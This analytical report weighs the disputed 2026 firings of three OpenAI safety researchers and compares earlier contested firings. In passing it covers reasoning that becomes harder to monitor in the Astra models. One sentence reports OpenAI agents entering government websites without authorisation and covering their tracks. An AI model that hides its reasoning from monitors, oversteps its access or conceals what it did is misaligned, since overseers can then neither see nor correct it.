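| Who received the information | METR | They name no recipient |
| What he did wrong | OpenAI told him it was the way he communicated | He mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures |
| Whether he could talk to METR | It was his job | OpenAI invited METR in, and has not publicly linked the firings to it |
| The rules | Still developing, and he tried to follow them | "Clear policies", which OpenAI does not quote |

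The two accounts contradict each other less directly than they appear to in the public argument. Both could be broadly true if OpenAI asked Korbak to talk to METR and later found fault with how he did it.

OpenAI may have objected to the channel Korbak used to communicate with METR. This reading has the most evidence behind it, because it fits Korbak's phrase about "the way" he communicated, OpenAI's complaint about procedures and the Journal's report about Signal. An employee might use an unapproved app simply because the person he has to reach is on it. Dismissal would seem harsh if that were the only reason, but OpenAI reportedly said that Signal was only part of it.

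OpenAI may also have objected to what Korbak told METR. He had worked on why the reasoning of the Astra models had become harder to monitor, so he probably knew things about their design that METR did not need for its seven questions. He might have considered such information useful background, while OpenAI may have considered it a leak. This would match the suspicion about model designs in Free Press Journal. There is no public evidence that he shared such information with METR, and according to the letter, none of the three dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs.

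Korbak's permission to talk to METR may also have expired. METR finished its visits on 16 August and published its report ten days later. If Korbak kept talking to the same people in September, he may have seen this as part of the same working relationship, while OpenAI may have thought his role had ended with the report. Or OpenAI may have objected to how he communicated. He could have promised METR data before his managers had agreed to release it, or been franker about disagreements inside the company than they liked.

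The head of safety may also have given him only part of the reason. OpenAI alleges a pattern of misconduct as well as the further breach, while Korbak says he heard a single sentence about METR. He could be reporting that meeting accurately and still not know the main reason OpenAI fired him.

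## Balesni's shared materials and Wang's access to an executive's email

OpenAI gave Korbak a reason in person, but it is less clear what the company told Balesni. In the post on X that the Associated Press quotes, Balesni wrote that he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, but that is his view of the motive. The News International reported his other explanation, that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. That may be what OpenAI told him, or his own summary of what he saw as the problem. The letter doesn't resolve this, because Korbak and colleagues defended Balesni's conduct without describing the accusation against him.

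### Balesni's work with other companies

OpenAI has made no public accusation against Balesni that it did not also make against Korbak and Wang. Free Press Journal reported that all three were suspected of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

Balesni's answer concerns a project that went beyond OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni was "stewarding cross-company work on commitments to prevent loss of monitorability". Monitorability is people's ability to tell what a model is doing. A design that hides some of a model's reasoning may be cheaper to run, so a company that gives it up alone risks falling behind. Several companies might be willing to give it up if the others did too, but they would first have to define what they were giving up, which is difficult without discussing how real models work. The researchers wrote that the effort "can only succeed through extensive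 communication with external parties", which seems right.

However, these outsiders may have been in a different position from METR, which had an agreement with OpenAI and does not sell models. Work across companies presumably involved people at OpenAI's competitors, and the letter doesn't name the recipients or mention any confidentiality agreement with them. An agreement between competitors about what not to build can also raise competition law questions. OpenAI's lawyers might therefore have wanted to see drafts that a safety researcher considered harmless.

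According to the letter, Balesni did this work "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", understood that senior people supported it, and "checked in with his reporting line". If so, his managers knew about the project, and OpenAI would have difficulty calling it a private venture. But an executive can support a project without having seen the documents shared as part of it. "Checked in" could mean that a manager approved each document, or that Balesni mentioned the work at a weekly meeting. The researchers may have chosen vague words to protect colleagues who still work at OpenAI, or because they had nothing more definite to report.

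The claim that Balesni had been discussing his work with the board deserves some weight. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports, citing CNBC, that the letter was addressed to board members as well as safety committees. Some of those people would have known whether the claim was true, so it would have been reckless to invent it.

OpenAI replied the next day and neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim. The company expressed support for the project's goal. According to Bot Mutiny, an internal memo attributed to a research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations, one of which was to keep advanced models monitorable. If OpenAI objected to this work at all, it therefore probably objected to something about how Balesni did it.

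It should be possible to find out. OpenAI presumably has the materials he shared and could compare the versions from before and after his edits. His messages to his managers would show what he asked and what they answered, and the board members could describe what they had agreed to. An outside reviewer would also need a list of recipients and the policy in force on the day he sent each document. If a manager had seen the edited version and told him to go ahead, OpenAI would have little basis for blaming him for sending it. If his managers knew only that he was talking to other companies, the dispute would depend on what he had left in the materials.

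### Why removing details may not be enough

The letter says that Balesni "took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". Whether that satisfied OpenAI's rules depends on their wording.

Some confidentiality policies protect particular information, such as a model's design or the results of an unreleased test, and allow employees to share a document once they have removed that information. Other policies protect whole documents, so employees cannot share anything marked internal until someone with authority releases it. Under such a policy, Balesni could have removed every sensitive sentence and still have broken the rule by sending the rest. A company might prefer this stricter approach because it does not have to trust each employee to judge what is sensitive.

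His judgement could also have differed from OpenAI's. A safety researcher may think first of technical details that would help a competitor build a better model. Executives may care just as much about release dates or what the company would concede in a negotiation. When METR published its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI itself decided what to remove. Balesni's editing gave the company the same protection only if someone else at OpenAI had checked it.

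The text left in a document can also reveal what its author deleted. Suppose a researcher removes every mention of OpenAI's models from a proposed commitment but keeps a rule that no more than a tenth of a model's reasoning may go unwritten. A competitor could guess that OpenAI already has a model near that limit, and someone who had heard other things about the model could guess more. OpenAI could then truthfully say that the details had got out, even though the researcher had honestly removed them.

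But a policy that treated every such inference as a leak would make Balesni's job nearly impossible. If OpenAI asked him to negotiate limits on model design, it must have expected him to say something about model design. The date also matters, because a detail that was secret in August may have been in the news by September.

### The article about Astra

One such detail became public on 1 September, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*. It reported that a technique that improved the performance of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model would also make the model reveal less of its "thinking". Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, calls the technique "recurrent depth" or "looped Transformers" and says that OpenAI used it for part of the model.

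An ordinary transformer runs its calculations once through a stack of layers, each doing part of the processing, before it produces the next piece of text. A looped transformer can run them through some of the same layers several times first. This lets it do more work between words, and nobody can read that work as English. Kahn reports that looping can make models considerably more efficient. But it also makes a model less dependent on writing out its steps when a task is hard.

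Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied publicly that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and would share more about Astra's design later. He and several other OpenAI researchers criticised The Information for causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of loops so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

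Korbak and colleagues deny that they were the source and say they do not know who was. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of this leak. The statements that CBS News and Forlini quote do not mention The Information, and Pachocki aimed his criticism at the publication. The researchers seem to have been answering rumours among OpenAI's staff. Investigators may have asked them about the article in private, but the letter does not say so.

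The later report about an "outside expert" is closer to this accusation because the article was also about model designs, but giving designs to an expert is different from giving them to a reporter. OpenAI has not publicly said that it suspected the expert of passing the information on.

The researchers argue, with some justification, that they had no reason to leak the story because it undermined their work on limits that several companies would accept. Kahn found that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Publicizing the technique to every competitor could have made those companies less willing to rule it out. The article could also have made OpenAI's executives more wary of the people negotiating for the company.

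But someone worried about monitorability could also have wanted the public to know. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the 2025 paper that all three had worked on recommended that developers report changes of this kind. Pachocki had also worked on that paper, so agreeing with its recommendations does little to identify who leaked, and motive is poor evidence here in either direction.

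Knowledge of the technique doesn't do much to narrow down who the source was either. Korbak had studied why monitorability dropped in the Astra models and probably knew about the loops, but the several colleagues who publicly defended OpenAI's use of them also knew. The journalists know who their source was and are unlikely to tell anyone. OpenAI could look for messages between its staff and the publication, though a careful source would not have used a work account. Without such evidence, the three researchers have no practical way to prove that they were not the source.

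### Wang and the executive's mailbox

Wang is much clearer than Balesni about what OpenAI told her. According to Forlini, she wrote on X that OpenAI said it fired her for accessing the email of an executive, whom she did not name. OpenAI has not publicly described this accusation, so Wang is the only public source for both the accusation and her response.

Wang acknowledges that she had access. "OpenAI delegated that access to me for recruiting," she wrote in a thread that Bot Mutiny quotes from TechCrunch's report. Delegated access lets one person use another's mailbox without the password, and assistants and recruiters often need it to arrange interviews. Wang says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that she could neither remove it herself nor log out.

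The two sets of messages then appeared together in her inbox, with nothing to show whose they were. By her account, she clicked on a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive "within minutes", raised the access problem with IT again, and hid none of this.

OpenAI has not publicly disputed that it gave Wang the access or that IT failed to remove it. TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had violated, and OpenAI did not directly answer. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct involved "mishandling research information" and went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. An executive's email can contain research, but "research information" would be an odd way to describe the problem if Wang had only opened a message by accident.

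### Access to an account and permission to read a message

Someone with access to an executive's mailbox may have permission to read only some of the messages in it. A recruiter, for example, might need to see a candidate's reply and the executive's calendar, but would have no business opening a message about a lawsuit or an unreleased model. Mail systems usually can't separate the two, so the company relies on the recruiter to open only what the job requires.

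Wang's permission also seems to have ended before her access did. She says she no longer needed the mailbox, so the original purpose would not have justified reading the message. She also says she opened it by accident and had already tried to give up the access. That would be a good defence against a charge of snooping, but a weaker one if OpenAI's rules made employees responsible for any sensitive message they opened, whatever the reason. Even then, few people would think it fair to fire someone for a single click.

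The letter says that Wang "accidentally clicked on a sensitive email", but not how much of it she read, what it was about, or how long the two sets of messages had been mixed together. If they were mixed for weeks, she may well have opened others by mistake, since she had no easy way to tell whose they were. Those might have been too trivial to mention. OpenAI might also have seen a long list of them and concluded that they could not all have been accidents.

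It is also unclear why OpenAI would treat the incident as grounds for dismissal if the executive already knew about it. The executive may never have believed her explanation, or may have accepted it at the time and investigators reopened the matter later. OpenAI may also have had another complaint, such as something she did with the information afterwards, but it has made no such allegation against her in public.

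### The logs and tickets

Records that OpenAI should already have could settle much of Wang's case. IT departments usually track requests as tickets, which show when someone made a request, who handled it and when they closed it. If Wang is right, there should be a ticket or message asking IT to remove her access from before she opened the sensitive email, and another from soon afterwards. The mail system's settings may also show when an administrator granted the access and when someone removed it.

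The mail system may have a log showing who opened each message and when. Investigators could compare that time with the time of Wang's message to the executive to check whether "within minutes" is accurate. They could also check whether she had searched the mailbox, forwarded anything or reopened the email later. A single opening followed by a prompt report would strongly support her account. Repeated searches for sensitive subjects would be very hard to explain as an accident.

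Such logs can be misleading because mail programs often download messages automatically, and a log may record this as access. Wang could appear to have opened hundreds of messages when her computer had only copied them. Companies also delete logs after a time, and some don't record every time a message is opened. If there is no ticket, she may still have asked someone in IT in a chat or in person.

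Someone secretly reading an executive's email would be unlikely to ask IT twice to remove her access, and even less likely to tell the executive. If the records confirm that Wang took those steps, her explanation is much more likely than deliberate snooping, though no log can show what she intended. The executive could confirm the most important of those steps without revealing what was in the message.

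### How the three cases compare

| | Korbak | Balesni | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissal, as the employee tells it | The way he communicated with METR | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The News International | Accessing an executive's email |
| Who received information | METR | Unnamed outsiders | Her account mentions nobody |
| Permission the employee claims | He was METR's technical contact | Senior people supported the work, and he checked in with his managers | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting |
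| Mistake the employee admits | None | None | Opening one message by accident |
| Most useful records | His messages to METR and the rules for contact with it | The shared documents and his managers' replies | IT tickets, mailbox logs and her message to the executive |

Korbak's and Balesni's cases are similar because both men had jobs that required them to talk to outsiders about confidential work. The likely question in each case is whether they shared too much or shared it in the wrong way. Wang's case, as she describes it, is about something she saw inside the company. Her account of the mailbox could be completely true even if both of her colleagues had broken the rules, and opening the email improperly would not make their conversations with outsiders improper.

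OpenAI nevertheless described the misconduct of all three as a single pattern. Forlini reported that the pattern included a number of violations, so the company may mean that each of them broke the rules repeatedly. Wang admits only to opening an executive's email once, by accident, which is not a pattern by itself. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether it believes she did more than she has said or is using the word for a collection of different problems.

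The course of the investigation might explain why such different cases ended in the same week. A company looking for a leak could check who had sent material to outsiders and who had opened sensitive messages, and find unrelated problems along the way. The "pattern" would then be whatever problems the search found. OpenAI may instead think the three acted together, but it has not publicly accused them of that, and nothing in their accounts connects Wang's access to the executive's email with what the other two shared.

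Describing all three firings the same way makes each accusation harder to judge. A reader who hears that OpenAI fired three people for mishandling sensitive information may assume that Wang passed secrets to an outsider, which she says was not the reason she was given. If that impression is wrong, OpenAI could correct it by saying which of the three it accuses of sharing information outside the company, without revealing what the information was.

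## The claim that the stated reasons are a pretext

None of the three researchers called OpenAI's reasons a pretext in their letter or in the posts that reporters quoted, although NPR used the word when it summarised their position. Wang came close to saying that the stated reasons were not the real ones, Balesni made an accusation that can be read in more than one way, and Korbak mostly disputed something else.

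### What each researcher claims

Balesni is the only one who named a motive. AFP quotes him as writing that he believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". This could mean that executives disliked the three employees' views on safety and used the rules on confidential information as a pretext. It could also mean that Balesni shared materials with outsiders because he thought safety required it, and that OpenAI fired him for doing so. In that case, he and the company would agree on why he was fired but not on whether he had done anything wrong.

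According to Forlini, Wang wrote that others before them had left OpenAI "under suspicious circumstances" and urged employees to take a stand against "this kind of maneuver". A maneuver is deliberate, so this is the closest any of them came to accusing OpenAI of inventing a reason. She also warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, "without being told why", though she says OpenAI told her it was for accessing an executive's email. She may not believe that this was the real reason, or she may have been thinking of her two colleagues.

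Korbak reported what OpenAI told him about his communication with METR and answered that talking to METR was his job. His answer disputes that this was a good reason to fire him, and he could be right even if it was OpenAI's real reason.

The joint letter is milder than the posts by Balesni and Wang, which appeared the same day. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they feared "the norms inside OpenAI are shifting", but did not accuse anyone of lying about the reasons. If the norms had shifted without anyone telling them, both they and OpenAI could be sincere in disagreeing about whether they had broken the rules. They may have chosen the milder tone because they wanted help from the people they were writing to, or because it was as far as all three could agree to go.

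### The word "pretext" in the letter

The word "pretext" appears once in the letter, where Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI not to use their firing as "a pretext for stepping away from those partnerships", meaning its plans to place outside safety auditors inside the company. They were worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to limit the auditors. That is a different complaint from saying that OpenAI gave a false reason for the firings.

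Either complaint could be right without the other. OpenAI might have fired all three for serious misconduct and then cited the case as a reason to limit METR's access. Or it might have fired them in retaliation and still given auditors access, perhaps partly to quiet the criticism. OpenAI's reply that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors addressed the worry about auditors, but is very weak evidence about why it fired the three.

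### What OpenAI denies

In its reply of 9 October, OpenAI denied that it had fired the three for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It also praised their willingness to challenge ideas. This fits the denial but is weak evidence for it, because a company whose remaining safety staff were nervous would have wanted to say something similar whatever its reasons for the firings.

Wang warned of punishment both for raising concerns and for working closely with outside safety groups, but OpenAI denied only the first. It has not ruled out that the firings were linked to METR. It told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that such sharing was part of it. OpenAI's denial could therefore be true even if it fired at least one of the three over how they worked with outsiders.

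It can also be hard to separate raising a concern from sharing information. Suppose a researcher tells an evaluator that a new design will make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The researcher sees this as raising a safety concern, while the security department sees it as disclosing the design of an unreleased model. The company could fire the researcher for that conversation and sincerely say that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns.

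Nolan concluded from the firings that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A company with that much control has a reason to punish unauthorised sharing even by employees whose opinions it doesn't mind. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI cared about the sharing itself. But it also means a strict confidentiality rule can suppress safety information even if nobody at the company intends to retaliate.

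### The timing

All three posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before OpenAI fired them, according to The Straits Times. On 10 September Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang warned about the danger of speeding towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep improving themselves. She was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and who accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

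If OpenAI dismissed the three between 28 September and 1 October, it did so 18 to 21 days after Balesni's post and 17 to 20 days after Korbak's.

The company was under pressure that week. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions. OpenAI launched a different model instead at its developer conference on 29 September, and signed a voluntary safety pledge at the White House the same week. The Washington Post reported the Federal Trade Commission's investigation on 30 September, and the California attorney general's subpoena also came that week. On 1 October, the security firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites without authorisation.

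OpenAI had already admitted that its leaders missed the significance of internal warning signs before the Hugging Face incident, so executives might well have worried about what safety staff would say next to regulators or anyone else.

However, a company thinking mainly about its reputation would hardly have chosen that week to fire three safety researchers. Firing them also could not stop them from answering a regulator's questions, and it gave them a grievance. OpenAI may have misjudged how people would react, or it may have thought the matter could not wait. The second is somewhat more likely if investigators had found something they thought was serious.

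It also matters when OpenAI learned of the federal investigation. The Post's report appeared on the third of the four days on which the dismissals probably took place, so the company may have acted before the investigation was public. Agencies often contact a company before the press hears of an inquiry, but there is no public evidence of when OpenAI found out.

### What closeness in time can show

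Korbak, Balesni and Wang posted so regularly that autumn that any day OpenAI chose to fire them would have fallen soon after a post. The short gap between the posts and the firings is therefore about what one would expect even if nobody at OpenAI minded the posts. Timing would be stronger evidence if an employee had worked quietly for years, criticised the company once and lost her job a few days later.

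Other events in the same weeks could also explain the timing of the dismissals. The Information published its article about Astra on 1 September, 27 to 30 days earlier, which is a plausible length for a leak inquiry. Korbak and Balesni both worked on the subject of the article, so investigators would have had good reason to question them, whatever they had posted. The arrest of an engineer accused of bugging a meeting room could also have made the company's security staff more aggressive.

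OpenAI has not publicly said when or why it opened its investigation. If it did so before 10 September, the posts of 10 and 11 September cannot have prompted the investigation, although they could still have affected how severely executives responded to its findings. If someone ordered the investigation just after those posts, with no leak or complaint to explain it, the timing would be much stronger evidence of retaliation.

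### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI fired the three solely for misconduct. On this account, it found serious violations and would have fired anyone who committed them, including an employee who had never spoken about safety.

Another version of the claim is that the researchers did break a rule, but OpenAI punished them more harshly because of their safety work. In that case, a less outspoken colleague who had done the same thing would have received a warning. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that they no longer trusted him, and trust is a matter of judgement. A manager who already thinks of someone as a critic may see disloyalty in an ambiguous message that would have looked harmless from somebody else. The manager could then honestly deny that the criticism had played any part.

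There may also have been no breach. OpenAI might have invented one or made a mistake. If investigators misread a log or wrongly assumed that a rule was in force, the researchers would be innocent, but the stated reason would not be a pretext because OpenAI would have believed it. Korbak and colleagues suspected that a mistake of this kind led to the rumour about a board-level memo.

The table shows how much more likely each known fact would be under one explanation than under another. "Slightly" means up to about one and a half times as likely, and "moderately" means two or three times. These are rough judgements, since nobody has counted how often employers behave in these ways.

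| Known fact or claim | What it favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak says he received no written reason | Retaliation, with or without a breach | Very slightly |
| OpenAI dismissed three people with unlike cases in the same week | Harsher punishment for a lesser breach | Slightly |
| OpenAI says it investigated first | A real breach, serious or minor | Slightly |
| The researchers' own accounts leave room for a minor breach | A real breach, serious or minor | Moderately |
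| OpenAI left the further breach unspecified | None of the three | Hardly at all |
| Many other employees who criticised the pace of AI development are not known to have lost their jobs | Misconduct as the whole reason, over punishment for opinions | Moderately |
| The dismissals came soon after critical posts | Retaliation, with or without a breach | Slightly |

### Why the facts weigh as they do

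A company that gives its reason for a firing only verbally can more easily change it later, which would be useful if the reason were false. But lawyers commonly advise employers to put as little as possible in writing, even when they have a good case.

The differences between the three cases look more suspicious. The accusations that the researchers describe have little in common, but the researchers were colleagues and co-authors who all spoke openly about the dangers of AI. If OpenAI had wanted to get rid of these three, it might have searched their records until it found something on each. A thorough search would often find some violation by people who handle confidential material every day under rules that are still changing.

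But a leak inquiry would also have turned up unrelated problems, and it would have concentrated on people who dealt with outsiders. The cases may also be more alike than they seem. If all three exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, as the Wall Street Journal reported some of them did, OpenAI may have had a common reason for firing them that their own public accounts leave out.

The mixture of accusations counts against the idea that OpenAI made everything up. Someone inventing a reason to fire Wang would probably not have chosen her access to an email account, since the company had given her that access and she says she had asked IT to remove it. If the records support her, the accusation is easy to rebut. More likely, investigators came across her access and either took it too seriously or had grounds for concern that Wang has not mentioned.

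OpenAI's investigation is weak evidence against the claim of pretext, because the company ran it and has published none of its findings. The fact that there was an investigation makes it less likely that OpenAI made up its reasons entirely. But investigators usually establish what happened and leave the punishment to someone else, so even a careful investigation would not show whether the researchers' opinions influenced the decision to fire them.

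The researchers' defence does not rule out a minor breach. Even if everything in the letter about their conduct is true, a strict employer could still find a violation in each case. Their claim that they followed the working norms of the time is a firmer denial, but they could still have broken a written rule that nobody had been enforcing.

OpenAI's vague claim of a further breach should, by itself, hardly change anyone's mind. An outright lie would have been risky, because regulators were investigating OpenAI and the three might have been considering a lawsuit. But OpenAI worded the accusation so loosely that almost anything could count as the breach, which removes most of that risk. If OpenAI ever shows that the breach was serious and that it knew about it before the dismissals, that would be strong evidence that misconduct was the whole reason.

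### The staff who kept their jobs

The best evidence for OpenAI's denial is that many of its employees have criticised the pace of AI development without, as far as is publicly known, losing their jobs. The Pacing the Frontier petition had 394 signatories. Even if all three researchers signed it, 391 others did too, and the letter does not accuse OpenAI of punishing any of those others. The Straits Times noted that in the preceding weeks other AI employees had made statements similar to Balesni's remark about human extinction, and that people were speculating about why staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could speak so freely.

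The researchers described OpenAI as open to criticism until the week it fired them, writing in their letter that staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". If so, anyone who thinks OpenAI retaliated for their opinions has to explain what changed. The regulators' inquiries might explain it, since a company that tolerates criticism in ordinary times may see it as dangerous once investigators are collecting documents. But that is a guess, and the researchers suggested a different explanation in the same letter, that the norms had shifted.

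A company could hardly fire 394 people, but firing three might be enough to frighten the rest, and Wang thinks employees will take the firings as a warning. They would only learn to keep quiet if they believed OpenAI had fired the three for speaking, and OpenAI has publicly told them it did not. It has given them much less reassurance about informal contact with outside safety groups, so the firings are more likely to discourage such contact.

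The petition is therefore poor evidence about whether OpenAI punished the three for working too closely with outsiders. Most people who sign a petition do not talk to METR about confidential data. The other researchers who spoke to METR are a better comparison. Several of them told it things beyond its agreed questions, but OpenAI announced only three dismissals. It may have singled out Korbak from people who behaved in much the same way, or he may have done something the others did not, such as using an unapproved channel.

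The public facts make it unlikely that OpenAI invented all three breaches. They are much less useful for deciding whether there was serious misconduct or a lesser breach that OpenAI punished too harshly, because most of them fit both explanations. The content of the further breach would do most to distinguish between them, but OpenAI has not disclosed it. The answer may also differ from person to person. Wang's dismissal looks the most disproportionate, provided her account is complete, because she says she reported her own mistake within minutes. For Korbak and Balesni, the answer depends more on what they told people outside the company and whether a colleague who was less outspoken about safety would have kept his job after telling them the same things.

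## Earlier firings at OpenAI whose reasons were disputed

Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI" under suspicious circumstances, but the statement Forlini quotes names nobody. "Pushed out" could include people who resigned under pressure. Wang may have had in mind departures like those of the heads of ethics and safety and the chief futurist, who announced in August 2026 that they were leaving, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Firings are easier to compare because the company makes the decision and usually gives a reason. Two earlier firings led to public disputes, Leopold Aschenbrenner's in April 2024 and Ryan Beiermeister's in January 2026. OpenAI fired Pavel Izmailov at the same time as Aschenbrenner, but much less is known about his case.

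### Aschenbrenner's document

Aschenbrenner worked on superalignment, a team OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far smarter than people. In April 2024 The Information reported, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, that OpenAI had fired him and Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear what they were accused of leaking. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, cited The Information as saying that Aschenbrenner had allegedly leaked to journalists, but Aschenbrenner describes a very different accusation.

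He gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He said the "leak" was a 2023 brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything the human brain can. He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he called "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time. By his account, he first checked it for sensitive information and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document still linked to internal slides, but the researchers could not open them.

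He said that when he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He replied that the superalignment team had publicly announced a four-year planning horizon a couple of months before he wrote the document. Anyone could have worked out the date from that announcement. But his reply did not cover the remark about preparedness, which OpenAI may have minded more.

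By his account, OpenAI also said he had not been forthcoming because he could not at first remember whom he had sent the document to. He said the document was more than six months old and had taken him a day to write. He had shared it from his work account, so the company could presumably have looked up the recipients. OpenAI also objected that he had told outsiders, including someone at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project.

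### His security memo to the board

Aschenbrenner believes the real trouble began with a different document, an internal memo he wrote in 2023. In it, he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key algorithms. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and leaders, and after a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. He says the human resources department then gave him an official warning. When OpenAI fired him, he says, it told him the memo was the reason for "a firing and not a warning".

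OpenAI denied that the memo led to his firing. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to a New York Times story that The Star ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

These two accounts differ less than they appear to. Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI would only have warned him about the shared document, not fired him, if he had not already had a warning over the memo. Employers often punish a second offence more severely, and OpenAI could maintain that it fired him for the second. But if he describes the first one accurately, it was telling board members about a security risk, which a board needs to know about. The memo would then have led to his firing, even though OpenAI could truthfully name another cause.

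It is also somewhat unclear which incident led Aschenbrenner to go to the board. The Times connected his memo to an early 2023 hack of OpenAI's internal messaging system. According to CryptoSlate, Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with that breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. If so, it cannot be the incident that he says happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, and her answer about the hack does little to settle whether his warning to the board was justified.

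Aschenbrenner says that shortly before the firing, a lawyer questioned him about his views on AGI, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. Investigators searched his files and messages, and he says they found the document during that search. By his account, OpenAI was investigating him before it knew about the alleged leak. He does not say what started the investigation, which could have been a leak unrelated to him.

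The questions about Altman's removal also suggest a motive that has little to do with safety. The Information described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined the attempt to force Altman out. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* noted that Aschenbrenner had not signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return. If OpenAI fired him for siding against Altman, the leak would still be a pretext, but the case would be little evidence of how the company treats people who warn about AI.

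Neither side is known to have published the memo or the shared document. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, but Futurism reported that it told Business Insider it disagreed with how Aschenbrenner characterised its work. Most of the detail therefore comes from Aschenbrenner, who had good reason to present himself well. He conceded that he had "ruffled some feathers" and could have been more diplomatic.

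He left without shares worth almost $1 million because he refused to sign the agreement that came with them. He then started an investment fund, which managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into ...*. Two people told Goldman they overheard him at a party telling the head of another company how many AI chips OpenAI had. Both men deny it, and Goldman reported that the alleged conversation was not the reason for the firing.

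### Izmailov and Beiermeister

Silicon UK reported that Izmailov had been on the superalignment team before he moved to work on reasoning, and that the two firings followed an internal investigation. The public accusation against him comes from a single unnamed source in The Information. He is not known to have answered it, and OpenAI is not known to have explained it. He may reject the accusation, accept it or have agreed not to discuss it, so his case should not count as a disputed firing. His website lists his work at OpenAI and his current posts at New York University and Anthropic. Anthropic has secrets of its own, so its decision to hire him is slight evidence that it did not think him careless with confidential information.

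OpenAI fired Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, according to the Wall Street Journal's report as recounted in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, OpenAI told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false".

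The Journal's unnamed sources said Beiermeister had opposed adult mode, a planned setting that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. Altman had announced it in October 2025. OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with any concern she had raised at the company. In the statement the Journal published, Beiermeister denied discriminating against anyone but did not say that adult mode was the real reason. She could be right that the accusation is false even if her opposition to adult mode played no part in the firing. A council that advises OpenAI on well-being had also asked it to reconsider the plan.

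OpenAI has not published evidence for the accusation, and doing so without exposing the colleague would be hard. It would be even harder for Beiermeister to prove that the alleged conduct never happened. It is not publicly known whether she took legal action or reached a settlement.

| Person and date | Reported reason | Employee's answer | Evidence published | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
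| Aschenbrenner, April 2024 | Leaking information | The document was harmless, and the memo to the board decided the penalty | Only his own account | He gave up his shares and started a fund |
| Izmailov, April 2024 | Leaking information | None known | None | He went on to New York University and Anthropic |
| Beiermeister, January 2026 | Sex discrimination | "Absolutely false" | None | Not publicly known |

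### Comparison with the 2026 firings

Aschenbrenner's case is most like Balesni's. Both men shared material with people outside OpenAI after cutting what they considered sensitive, and both thought this was an accepted part of the job. Aschenbrenner removed a technical detail, and by his account OpenAI then objected to a remark about planning. His case shows that a researcher and the company can disagree about what is sensitive.

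After June 2024, safety staff at OpenAI could have known that the company had fired a researcher for sending an edited document to outsiders, which also weakens the argument that the 2026 firings came without warning. A cautious employee might have asked for written permission from then on. However, Balesni's and Korbak's jobs required them to work with outsiders, and OpenAI had since invited METR to examine confidential records, so they could reasonably have thought that the company had become more open.

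If sharing of this kind was normal in both periods, OpenAI may have tolerated it from most employees and punished it in a few. That would support the suspicion that it treats critics more harshly. But safety researchers may also overestimate what they can share, since they talk to outside colleagues more than most staff do and see the benefits of sharing. The best test would be whether OpenAI knew of others who had sent out similar documents, and what it did about them. Aschenbrenner said such sharing "happened all the time", but he did not identify anyone else who had done it.

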